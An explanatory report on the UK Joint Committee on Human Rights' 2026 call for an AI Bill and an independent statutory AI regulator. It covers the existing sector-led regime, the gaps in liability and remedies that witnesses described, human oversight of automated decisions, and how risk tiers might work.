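# The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' case for a statutory AI regulator

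## The committee, its inquiry and how the UK regulates AI today

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, recommended that the UK government bring in a dedicated AI Bill and set up a single, independent regulator for artificial intelligence. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry of a little over a year. The regulator would be statutory, meaning that an Act of Parliament would create it and set its powers and duties. The UK has no such body now. Existing regulators use the powers they already hold to deal with AI in their work, and ministers have asked them to follow a few general principles that are not law. The committee judged the legal landscape "patchy and confused". In its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel,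 said that no country yet has an approach to AI that is "fit for purpose".

### The committee and how it made its report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights considers human rights in the UK, but not individual cases. The House of Commons and the House of Lords each appoint up to six of its members. At publication, half of its twelve members were from Labour, the governing party, whose ministers the committee was asking to legislate. The others were three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and one crossbencher, a peer with no party.

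The committee can demand documents, question witnesses and appoint specialist advisers, but it cannot make law or require a minister to propose any. The government has two months to respond to a report of this kind and may reject every recommendation in it. It missed the deadline for this report, 14 November 2026, and had still not replied when campaigners posted Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) on 1 December.

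The committee set out to establish whether existing law and regulation protect human rights well enough where AI is involved. Parliament's database entry for *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2025) gives the inquiry's start date as 25 July 2025, though the committee had already held a first hearing on 2 July. The transcript of that hearing, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), is uncorrected, like those of the February 2026 hearings, meaning that members and witnesses have not had the chance to correct it. At the July hearing, Lord Alton of Liverpool, the crossbench peer then in the chair, read out draft terms of reference. The questions included how far the law already protects people, how the UK's plans compare with the European Union's, and whether AI used by public bodies needs different treatment from AI used privately.

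The committee stopped accepting written evidence on 5 September 2025. It received over 70 submissions and held ten oral sessions. The 2026 witnesses listed on its inquiry page include Google, Meta and Microsoft, the AI company Locai Labs, the research organisation LawZero, three regulators and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, who appeared at the last session on 25 February. Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham, was the committee's special adviser.

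More than six months then passed before the committee agreed its text on 9 September 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, ten members attended the meeting, which Lord Alton chaired. The report has 233 paragraphs and ends with 59 numbered findings, which Rijo counts as 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations. The oral evidence describes AI as it stood in February 2026 at the latest, and the committee acknowledged that there had been many high-profile developments since and that it might return to the subject.

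### The principles-based regime

The present approach dates from March 2023. The Conservative government of Rishi Sunak set it out in a white paper, the kind of document in which ministers explain a policy before legislating for it, or instead of doing so. Its title was *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers proposed neither an AI Act nor an AI regulator. They gave the existing regulators five principles to apply, each within its own field:

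- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably throughout its life, and the people responsible for it should keep identifying and managing its risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, and to get an account of its decisions that suits the risk.
- Fairness: a system should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair outcomes in a market.
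- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for the system.
- Contestability and redress: a person whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

Ministers chose not to put these principles into an Act because they thought rigid legal requirements would discourage innovation and soon fall behind the technology. They wanted regulators to try the principles out first. They expected to legislate later to give regulators a duty to have due regard to the principles, but companies would have stayed subject only to whatever law each regulator already enforced. No government has introduced the duty since.

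Industry liked the design. Katherine Holden of techUK, the technology sector's trade association, told a parliamentary committee that regulators understand the rules in their own field, see how firms there apply the technology, and can tell where gaps might exist. Holden also said the UK had more than 95 regulators, which indicates how much coordination the approach requires.

Only a fraction of them have had a formal part in it. After responding to the consultation on the white paper in early 2024, the government wrote to 13 regulators asking how they were developing their approach to AI, and published their replies that May. The list in Data Protection Report (2024), a legal blog, is a fair map of the regime:

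- for finance, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England
- for physical safety, the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the medicines regulator
- for education, the schools inspectorate and the exams regulator
- for energy, communications and legal services, one body each
- across the whole economy, the regulators for personal data, competition and equality

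None of the 13 regulators specialises in policing, prisons or the benefits system, although the whole-economy regulators' powers extend to all three. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 UK regulators have a remit relating to AI and that none deals only with AI. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the Conservative government provided £10 million for regulators' AI capabilities and set up a steering committee to coordinate the regulators.

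Labour kept the design after winning the election of July 2024. When Narayan appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, he described the regime as "primarily sector-led". Changes since 2023 have come one subject at a time. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets conditions for decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement, and gives the data protection regulator new powers to require technical reports and compel witnesses. Narayan also told the committee of a specific criminal liability for model developers over the ability to create child sexual abuse material. Other changes favour growth. Regulators now have a growth duty to balance against their protective work, and the government has consulted on an AI Growth Lab, in which firms could test AI products with some of the usual rules relaxed.

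### Developers, deployers and the AI lifecycle

Much of the argument over a new regulator concerns which organisation the law should hold responsible, and at what point. If a supermarket chain buys software to rank thousands of applications for shop jobs, the company that designed and trained the software is the developer, and the supermarket, which uses it on real applicants, is the deployer.

The AI lifecycle runs from design through to later monitoring. At the design stage, the software company has to define "a good applicant" as something a computer can measure, such as a person who stays in the job for two years. David Leslie, professor of ethics, technology and society at Queen Mary University of London, argued at the committee's first hearing that choosing such a target is a human decision, as is every later choice about how to test the system and score its performance, so scrutiny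 has to begin at the design stage. In training, the software searches records of past employees for patterns and builds a statistical model from them. If women left sooner in the past because the shifts did not fit round childcare, the model may score women lower. Testing, release and the supermarket's daily use follow. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, because a ranking that treated applicants evenly in one town may not do so in another.

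Real supply chains are often longer. The software company may have built its product on a foundation model, a general model that a third company trained on large amounts of data and that serves as the base for many products. The applicant deals only with the supermarket and may never learn that software ranked the applications.

### The laws that already apply

No UK statute specifically regulates AI, but the general law still applies to it. Narayan argued before the committee that liability does not depend on whether an organisation uses AI or linear regression, a much simpler statistical method. Four bodies of law provide most of the protection for human rights.

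The Human Rights Act 1998 binds public bodies, and private organisations when they carry out public functions. A council that used the software to rank job applicants would have to respect their rights under the Act, but the supermarket would not.

The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers and service providers, public or private, from discriminating on grounds such as sex, race and disability. It is the rejected applicant's most obvious protection, and the claim would ordinarily be against the supermarket. Under the Act's public sector equality duty, public bodies must also consider equality in everything they do.

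Data protection law, chiefly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018, applies to organisations that process personal data. Of the four laws, only this one regularly covers developers as well as deployers, because training a model on staff records also counts as processing.

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search services, providers of pornography and services where users encounter one another's content. It does not apply to the supermarket, or to chatbots that neither connect users with each other nor search the live web. Narayan said in February 2026 that ministers had sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring such chatbots under the Act.

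The committee's complaint about this body of law, in its press notice, is that it applies mainly at the point of deployment.

### The regulators and the AI Security Institute

Three of the 13 regulators gave evidence together at the Joint Committee on Human Rights' hearing on 4 February 2026, and their descriptions of their own work show how differently parts of the regime operate.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. William Malcolm, one of its executive directors, called it a whole-economy regulator whose remit covers any processing of personal data in the AI supply chain, from model training to a health app on a phone. The ICO has no role where no personal data is involved.

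Ofcom is the sector regulator for communications, which includes post, broadcasting and, under the Online Safety Act, online platforms. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, said its powers over AI apply to particular uses within those fields, and that new products such as image generators can fall on the "fuzzy, grey edge" of its remit. Ofcom employs around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

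The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law in England, Scotland and Wales. It is also the official human rights body for England and Wales, and for Scottish matters that Westminster still controls. Its remit is the closest of the three to the committee's. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, explained that it has stronger powers to enforce the Equality Act than the Human Rights Act.

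Regulators coordinate partly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, formed in July 2020, whose four members are the ICO, Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. The EHRC is not a member. Breeze mentioned a one-off project on fairness in AI through the forum and said that Ofcom talks to the EHRC, but he also spoke of "different intensities of relationship" and of sharing an office with the ICO. The forum cannot direct its members, and they are not accountable to it.

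The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside government. The Sunak government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it in 2025. Narayan, who was not yet a minister at the time, told the committee that the new name reflected the growing weight of national security in its work. With developers' agreement, its staff test advanced models, often before release, for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. AISI has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a release. Nor could it act on an applicant's complaint about a supermarket's software.

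### The Framework Convention

The committee uses the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as its reference point for what the law ought to achieve. The Council of Europe is a 46-country human rights organisation that includes the UK and is separate from the European Union. The convention is the first legally binding international agreement on AI, and it commits its parties to keeping activities across the AI lifecycle consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

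The UK signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it and so is not bound by it. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in a copy from October 2026, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member.

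How much ratification would change in the UK depends on how the government chooses to treat private organisations. The convention directly covers public authorities and private organisations acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from all other private organisations, but may decide how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". In February, the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne asked Narayan how the UK would extend its obligations to the private sector. The minister replied that whether it would do so was "still an open question". He saw no significant obstacle to ratifying the convention, but expected it to require an extensive programme of work.

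The regulators expected the convention to change little. Stephenson understood it as bringing together existing human rights standards without creating new regulatory powers, and Malcolm thought it would make no material difference to the ICO's powers. The committee wants more than ratification would deliver on that reading. According to Rijo, it asks for an AI Bill that gives the convention full effect.

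### The Bill that ministers promised

An AI Bill of some kind has been government policy before. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which lists the laws a government plans to bring forward, the new Labour government undertook to seek legislation placing requirements on those who develop "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". That wording covers the handful of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but not the supermarket or its software supplier.

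The government had still not introduced even this narrower Bill when the committee reported, more than two years after the King's Speech. At a hearing in October 2025, a witness passed on a rumour that the consultation had slipped into the following year, and quoted the government as saying the Bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's" (UK Parliament, uncorrected transcript). In June 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond was still asking ministers in a Lords debate what they made of the case for a Bill covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

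Andy Burnham took over from another Labour prime minister in July 2026. On 20 July, Narayan rose from junior minister to Minister of State for AI, with a post in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the right to attend Cabinet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights welcomed the promotion and reasoned that, because the same person was still in charge of AI, the evidence it had taken under the previous prime minister remained useful.

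Nine days after the report came out, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business and science committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham used stronger language on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the prime minister. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. In the exchange transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he read from a letter he had just received from AISI, which warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. That concern is again about the most advanced developers. The human rights committee also wants the most powerful systems under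 control, but its report deals at least as much with AI already at work in the UK, including software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for discipline and scans faces in public places.

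## What the committee finds wrong with the present regime

The committee argues that UK law deals with AI too late and mostly holds the wrong organisation responsible. Someone harmed by an AI system can sometimes sue the employer or public body that used it. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, the company that built the system may have passed the cost on by contract, and the person may never learn that software played a part. The committee sets out these failings roughly in the order they arise in a system's life, and concludes that the UK needs both a change in the law and a new AI regulator. Parliament could deal with some of the failings without a new regulator, by creating a legal duty for the courts or existing regulators to enforce. Others call for a public body with technical staff and powers that no regulator now has.

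### The rights at stake

The committee concentrates on three rights. The right to equality and non-discrimination protects people from worse treatment because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability, and from rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group. The right to privacy and data protection limits what others may find out about a person and what they may do with the information. The right to an effective remedy entitles people to have breaches of their rights recognised and corrected, without which the other two rights would have little practical effect.

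The Joint Committee on Human Rights gives four examples of harm in the summary of its report. People have used AI to make sexualised deepfake images of women and girls. Software has profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people, and has flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Cameras have scanned and recognised people's faces in public places without their consent.

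The committee considers the risks "particularly acute" for groups that are already minoritised. Bias in the records from which a system learns is among the reasons its witnesses gave. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) from four campaign groups on 29 October, Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK called this a chicken-and-egg problem for predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime from police data, because new data will carry the old bias until policing changes. Leaving race out of the data is not enough, because other details can stand in for it. tèmítópé lasade-anderson, who runs Glitch, a charity that works against technology-enabled discrimination towards black women, gave postcodes as an example. Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, described a Durham Constabulary tool that relied heavily on postcode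 to predict reoffending and helped officers decide whether to prosecute someone or offer a rehabilitation programme.

Ordinary testing can hide such differences from a developer who checks only average accuracy. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) of 2 July, David Leslie imagined a system that is right 80% of the time overall, but 98% of the time for one demographic group and 40% for another. These figures are consistent if the first group makes up about 70% of cases.

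Louise Hooper, a barrister at Garden Court Chambers, thought public services were making matters worse by using AI first on "people with no power" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 17 December 2025). She would rather the government tried its systems on tax avoiders and commercial litigants, who can afford to complain, before using them on benefit claimants.

Lord Sewell of Sanderstead, a Conservative member, suggested to the campaigners in October that sufficiently accurate facial recognition might be fairer than a police officer's instinct. Carlo conceded that the Metropolitan Police's algorithm had "got a lot better", but did not think accuracy was the central issue. A camera that checks every passer-by intrudes on their privacy even if it never makes a mistake. Better technology would therefore weaken the committee's argument about discrimination but not its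 argument about privacy.

### Duties fall on deployers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that the law applies mainly once an AI system is in use. Data protection law also covers training, but most legal duties fall on the employer, hospital or council that uses a system, even if it had no part in the design.

Contracts can shift more of the cost onto the organisations that deploy AI. A company that sells recruitment software to a supermarket might exclude liability for discriminatory rankings, or require the supermarket to cover any claims. If a rejected applicant then wins a claim under the Equality Act, the supermarket pays the compensation and cannot recover it from the supplier. The committee says that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful, have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot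 the risk. It wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that insurers in the United States were asking their regulators for permission to exclude widespread AI-related liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. If an uninsured developer sells a system to a government department and passes on the risk, the taxpayer pays when the system fails.

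A careful deployer may still be unable to protect itself from bias in the model it uses. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told the committee on 29 October that if a large language model tends towards bias, the bias spreads into every product that other companies build on it (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). He said the deployers at the end of the chain cannot audit the model for bias and may lack the technical knowledge to try. He also said that very few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying AI, except in safety-focused fields such as medicine.

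Developers may not always be able to remove bias. Leslie told the committee that stereotypes arise from patterns across a whole dataset, so there is no single item to delete. He added that with the largest datasets it becomes "almost impossible" to go through and deal with bias effectively. A sensible duty on developers would therefore have to cover what they test for and what they tell their customers, as well as what they fix.

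Parliament could impose such a duty without creating a regulator. Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, compared AI with knives. The law bans the manufacture of some knives, restricts who may buy others, and punishes people who carry them without good reason or use them to threaten anyone. Legislation could similarly divide liability for AI along the supply chain, and courts would apply it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence*, a submission to the inquiry, calls for a liability framework for cases that involve several organisations. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, pointed out that whoever is in charge of procurement can already refuse to buy from a developer that does not meet set conditions, though she added that responsibility was not currently being assigned this way.

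A regime that relies on liability depends on someone bringing a claim, so a developer that expects few claims has little reason to change its design.

### No general check before release

A regulator could act before anyone has a legal claim to bring. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says that regulators currently have no power to test and evaluate AI systems before release, or to block the release of any they consider an unacceptable risk. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, attributes this to AISI's lack of statutory powers, but the two gaps are separate. Giving AISI a legal right to inspect frontier models would not allow the equality regulator to examine recruitment software or keep it off the market. AISI's priorities also differ from the committee's. Birtwistle said that AISI had dropped references to algorithmic bias from its stated agenda.

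Birtwistle cited the medicines regulator as an exception. It works from a safety case, in which a supplier must show that a product is safe before anyone may use it. It can also look back along the supply chain, which most other regulators cannot do.

Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI in policing was "a complete wild west", in which the 43 territorial police forces could deploy it in 43 different ways. The forces had no central capacity for testing products on police data and often relied on suppliers' marketing claims. They were also writing their own policies on what counts as lawful use of live facial recognition.

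UK law does not rule out the most dangerous uses either. According to Rijo, the committee found no UK equivalent of the bans it wants on practices such as inferring people's emotions. Ruiz Diaz worried that the UK could become a "dumping ground" for technologies that nearby countries do not allow. An Act could ban a practice, and existing regulators or prosecutors could enforce the ban.

Testing is different because somebody has to run the tests, interpret the results and decide what risk is acceptable, though not necessarily a new body. At the July hearing, Ravi Naik, legal director of the law firm AWO, wanted regulators to have powers over developers before deployment. He left open whether a dedicated AI regulator, an existing regulator or a network of regulators should oversee how foundation models work.

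It is uncertain how much a test before release would catch. The research project PROBabLE Futures (2025) described testing general models, such as large language models, as extremely challenging, and recommended continuing to evaluate them where organisations use them. Kiden said that even technical specialists had not agreed on a good measure of safety. Both points favour a body that keeps monitoring systems after release, rather than relying on a single decision beforehand. Whether any regulator should have the power to refuse approval is a separate dispute.

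### Why remedies fail in practice

To challenge an AI-assisted decision, a person has to know that AI was used, and Lefley considered this the basic obstacle. She gave the example of retrospective facial recognition, which police use to search for a match to a face in an existing image. An arrested person cannot find out whether it contributed to the case, because the police have no duty to disclose it. By her account, Home Office evidence released two weeks before the December hearing showed that algorithms in use for over a year were 100 times more inaccurate for black women than for white women. The women affected could not tell from this evidence whether the software had misidentified them.

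People who know about a system may still have to work out for themselves what it did. Carlo told the committee about Sarah Meredith, a young woman who needed a liver transplant and whose chances depended on a computer-generated score. Meredith and her family discovered that her age was the obstacle, and that changes in her other data would not have brought her an offer of a transplant. According to Carlo, no human oversaw the score and there was no appeals process.

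Proving the cause of a harm is harder still. A discriminatory ranking might come from the foundation model, the software company's choice of target or the way the supermarket set up the product, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Developers often refuse to disclose it, arguing that their systems are trade secrets. Naik called this "often a smokescreen", because many of the models are publicly available. Hooper thought the problem manageable even where the secrets are real, since commercial courts routinely handle confidential material in side hearings.

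Suing a private company to uphold one's rights is also expensive, costing a seven-figure sum before damages by Naik's estimate. Even a claimant with free representation may have to pay the other side's lawyers if the case fails. Legal aid is mainly for cases against the state, as is judicial review, the procedure for challenging the lawfulness of a public body's decision. Even with these routes available, Lefley knew of only one case about police use of facial recognition, though police had used it for years. Carlo feared that the small campaign groups that fund such challenges were becoming "regulators of last resort".

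The broadest evidence on remedies is a legal analysis that AWO carried out for the Ada Lovelace Institute. AWO's lawyers took four hypothetical uses of AI and asked, for each, which laws would protect the person affected and how realistic a claim would be. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that, according to the analysis, the mechanisms for exercising data rights and human rights would not work in most cases for most people. In July, Naik had shown the committee a table from the same study, so the two witnesses' accounts are one piece of evidence. That evidence is the judgement of experienced lawyers about hypothetical cases, not a count of real claims that failed.

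Leslie and Naik disagreed about how much transparency would achieve. Leslie called transparency and accountability "low-hanging fruits", because Parliament could require organisations to document their decisions without regulating any particular technology. Naik replied that accountability is far harder, since someone must still persuade a regulator to act or take a case to court. He also asked who the transparency is for, because regulators and the public need different information.

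An Act could by itself require disclosure. Hooper wanted to start by writing into statute the algorithmic transparency recording standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithmic tools they use. The government has made the standard mandatory, but she said that bodies were not using it properly. A statutory duty to disclose would let people know that they might have a claim, but it would not pay for the claim or provide them with an expert.

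Naik pointed to the Financial Ombudsman, which resolves complaints about financial firms free of charge and can investigate how a firm reached a decision. He raised the possibility of an AI ombudsman with similar powers. Of the failings the committee identifies, the failure of remedies is the best reason to create a public body of some kind. But it does not by itself show that one body should both settle individual complaints, as an ombudsman does, and supervise a whole field, as a regulator does.

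### The limits of human oversight

The committee does not accept that having a person make the final choice is a sufficient safeguard for automated decisions, although organisations often answer concerns this way. In its press notice, it says the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful human involvement.

Data protection law gives people specific safeguards, including a right to information, when a machine makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement. Lefley told the committee that people have no matching right to know when AI only informs a decision that a human takes. An employer that adds a reviewer to the process may therefore escape the extra safeguards. If the reviewer is a manager who must get through a long list of flagged workers at a minute each, with no explanation of the scores, the workers lose those protections and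 gain very little. Ruiz Diaz warned against treating the human as a "rubber stamp" and wanted specific rights to more information about how organisations reach decisions.

The phrase "human in the loop" also covers different arrangements. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes systems that people actively help operate from those they supervise, stepping in only when necessary. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, considers oversight meaningful if active involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a procedural formality.

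A person reviewing a machine's output needs some independent ground for disagreeing with it, as well as the authority to do so. Kevin Fong, a consultant anaesthetist and broadcaster, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ECG machines have long printed their own interpretation of the heart's electrical activity. The doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis, which is fair because doctors train for years to understand the technology and its limits. But Fong did not know how to apportion responsibility when nobody can explain how an algorithm reached its answer.

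Several witnesses thought Parliament had recently made matters worse. Carlo said the law used to prohibit significant automated decisions by default, and that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had "basically decimated" people's protections. Hooper reported a similar view among campaign groups. Janis Wong of the Law Society explained that organisations no longer need an individual's consent and can rely on another lawful basis.

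The committee recommends clarifying and strengthening the UK GDPR rules. Its case for a new body is weakest here, because Parliament could define meaningful human involvement more strictly, or extend the right to information to every significant decision that AI influences, and the ICO, which already enforces data protection law, would enforce the change.

### Fast-spreading harm and divided regulation

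A faulty AI product can repeat the same mistake wherever a customer uses it, so it can harm many more people than one prejudiced manager could. The committee warns that AI harms may occur "at a huge scale and very quickly". Carlo told the committee that a Department for Work and Pensions algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefits reviews. Big Brother Watch estimated from police figures that facial recognition had scanned around three million people in the first ten months of 2025, with less than 0.1% of scans leading to an identification and arrest.

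That percentage means the police scan more than a thousand faces for each arrest. It is not an error rate, because most passers-by are not wanted for anything. Errors would be a further problem. If such a system wrongly flagged one face in a thousand, three million scans would produce 3,000 false alerts.

Responsibility for dealing with harms from AI is divided by sector and by type of harm. The committee complains that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", which leaves gaps where people suffer harm and cannot get redress. Birtwistle said that employment, recruitment, and benefits and tax administration have no regulator of their own, and that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools. Regulators that cover the whole economy, such as the ICO, fill only part of the gap. The ICO's remit depends on whether data is personal, but Alex Pirlot de Corbion of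 the campaign group Privacy International observed that much of the data going into AI systems is not personal, yet can reveal personal data about people.

Lefley found "almost too many" regulation and governance structures around policing but no one in charge of how the police use AI, so more rules would not necessarily help. According to lasade-anderson, existing equality, data protection and human rights laws were not designed to govern AI, and they rely on individuals, charities and under-resourced regulators to challenge harm after it happens. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* complains that the government has missed numerous chances to regulate AI over nearly a decade.

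A new legal duty on companies cannot fix fragmentation, because the problem concerns the regulators themselves. Someone has to notice when a harm falls between two regulators' remits and have the authority to act. The witnesses who agreed on this did not all want the committee's solution. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, a submission from a European non-profit law organisation, comes close to it, with a framework for every sector and an independent agency to assess risks. Lefley preferred to keep the sector regulators and add an authority to spot gaps. Birtwistle asked for more money and stronger powers for the existing regulators.

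Ruiz Diaz said that Amnesty had not settled its position. He recalled that at an earlier inquiry, many people in civil society had thought it better to make the existing regulators do their jobs properly. He doubted that one body could judge everything from facial recognition to benefits without huge resources and very clear guidelines. He also noted that England's rivers have a regulator, implying that having one does not guarantee protection.

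## The regulator the committee proposes

Witnesses disagreed about whether the UK needs a new regulator, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights firmly supported creating one, which it also calls an AI oversight body. The AI Bill would also have to create new duties for developers and deployers, or the regulator would have little to enforce. As Rijo points out, the committee did not draft clauses. Its proposal is therefore an outline, and whoever writes the Bill would have to make some of the hardest choices.

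### What the regulator would do

The committee wants the AI regulator to be the central point of contact for concerns about AI. Someone who suspects that an AI system has treated them unfairly must currently work out which regulator, if any, covers the problem. With a central contact, they could complain without first knowing whether the problem counts as discrimination, misuse of data or something else. But in its press notice, the committee does not propose giving the regulator an ombudsman's power to decide individual cases or award compensation. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants "avenues of redress" when something goes wrong, which could just mean the courts.

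The regulator would also monitor harms and risks from AI, and complaints would help it do this. If applicants to several employers reported similar rejections, a regulator that received all the complaints could notice that the employers used the same software. But people do not complain about systems they have never heard of, so the regulator would also need information from companies. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the UK's rules. The human rights committee does not mention such a duty in its press notice, though its transparency requirements could include one.

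The regulator would get much of its influence from codes of practice. According to Rijo, the committee prefers to put broad principles in the Act and leave the detail to codes, because a regulator can update a code faster than Parliament can amend an Act. This resembles the 2023 white paper, in which regulators interpret five general principles, except that the principles would be law. It also partly answers the objection ministers raised at the time, that rigid legal requirements would soon fall behind the technology.

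How far a code would bind companies depends on the legal weight the Act gives it. Under the Equality Act, courts must take a relevant code into account, but breaching the code is not in itself unlawful. The Online Safety Act gives codes more weight by treating a company that adopts the measures in Ofcom's codes as having met the corresponding duties, so companies have a strong reason to adopt them. That model would give the AI regulator more influence over developers' everyday decisions, but it would also make a weak code more damaging, since a company could follow it, harm people and still be safe from enforcement.

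In its summary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asks for strong penalties for "companies and organisations" that damage human rights through their use of AI. That wording covers deployers as well as developers, and could include a police force or government department. The committee does not specify in its summary or press notice how large a fine could be or whether individual directors could be liable.

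Rijo describes the regulator as "able to pull systems off the market". The committee does not list that power in its press notice, which gives codes of practice, transparency requirements and sanctions as examples. But the committee does complain there that regulators cannot stop the release of a system that poses unacceptable risks. Prior approval would also achieve little if the regulator could not withdraw a system it had approved by mistake. A power of withdrawal therefore fits the proposal well, but the Bill would need to specify how much evidence the regulator must have and whether it could act in an emergency before hearing from the company.

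### Independence from ministers

A statutory regulator could compel companies to cooperate and would be harder for a government to redirect. Ministers renamed AISI in 2025 and gave national security more weight in its work without an Act of Parliament, but they would normally need one to change the regulator's duties.

Independence matters because the government has its own interests in AI. It wants the industry to grow, and the committee observes in its summary that the UK's approach has focused on the growth benefits. Public bodies are also major users of AI. Rijo reports that the committee points to AI already used to detect benefit fraud, predict crime and identify people in public places in real time. A regulator that took instructions from ministers would be poorly placed to sanction one of their departments.

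The committee does not say in its press notice who would appoint the regulator's leaders, or whether they would answer to Parliament or a minister. Sobel described a wider role than the notice does when he said the regulator should "set policy". In the UK, ministers usually set policy and answer to voters for it, while regulators apply it. An unelected body that decided which uses of AI the country should tolerate would be making political choices. The committee wants a public consultation on what to prohibit, which suggests it would not leave the most contentious of those choices to the regulator alone.

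### Existing regulators and AISI

The committee proposes a "single" AI regulator, but other bodies would apparently keep their powers over AI. In its press notice, the committee does not propose abolishing any existing regulator or removing AI from its remit. For example, it asks for stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions without suggesting that anyone other than the ICO should enforce them. Unlike the EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom, which gave evidence to the committee in February 2026, the new regulator would deal only with AI. It would most likely act directly in fields that have no regulator of their own, such as recruitment, and share the work with existing regulators elsewhere.

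If regulators share the work, it matters how much authority their coordinator has. It may have the power to give orders or, like the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, only to call meetings. If the AI regulator thought a chatbot unacceptably dangerous and Ofcom did not, a coordinator that could only call meetings could not settle the dispute.

The committee's report discusses AISI separately from the AI regulator. In its press notice, the committee treats AISI's lack of statutory power as a weakness but does not propose making it the regulator or giving it enforcement powers. In uncorrected evidence published by Parliament, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI complements the existing regulatory regimes with a deeper understanding of advanced models.

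AISI could support a new regulator in the same way. The regulator would use its legal powers to get access to a model, AISI's staff would test it, and the regulator would decide what to do about the results. This would avoid building a second team of scarce specialists. But developers might become more guarded with AISI once its findings could lead to a refusal or a fine.

Companies can withdraw voluntary access. *Human rights committee urges UK government to introduce new AI legislation* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. No UK law requires them to keep this commitment, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps it wants ministers to fill.

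Even with guaranteed access, AISI could not do all the regulator's technical work. For example, checking whether recruitment software marks down women who have taken time off to raise children requires different tests from AISI's, data from employers, and some knowledge of equality law.

### Levels of risk

The Joint Committee on Human Rights uses a definition of AI that ranges from email spam filters to powerful tools for scientific discovery. Applying the same rules to all of them would either burden spam filters with excessive paperwork or leave the most consequential systems almost unregulated. The committee therefore wants the Bill to sort AI by risk. Rijo reports that the committee gives planning social events, shopping and simple administrative tasks as examples of the lowest level. These would face fewer and lighter requirements. The obligations would grow with the risk, and the Bill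 would ban some uses at the highest level.

The committee wants to classify AI models as well as the systems that organisations build on them. This is difficult for a foundation model, because one customer may use it to plan parties and another to rank job applicants. If the law gave a model the risk level of its most dangerous use, nearly every general-purpose model would be high-risk. If the law treated a model as harmless until someone found a dangerous use for it, the developer would escape responsibility for faults that carry over into every product built on the model, which is the failing the committee most wants to correct.

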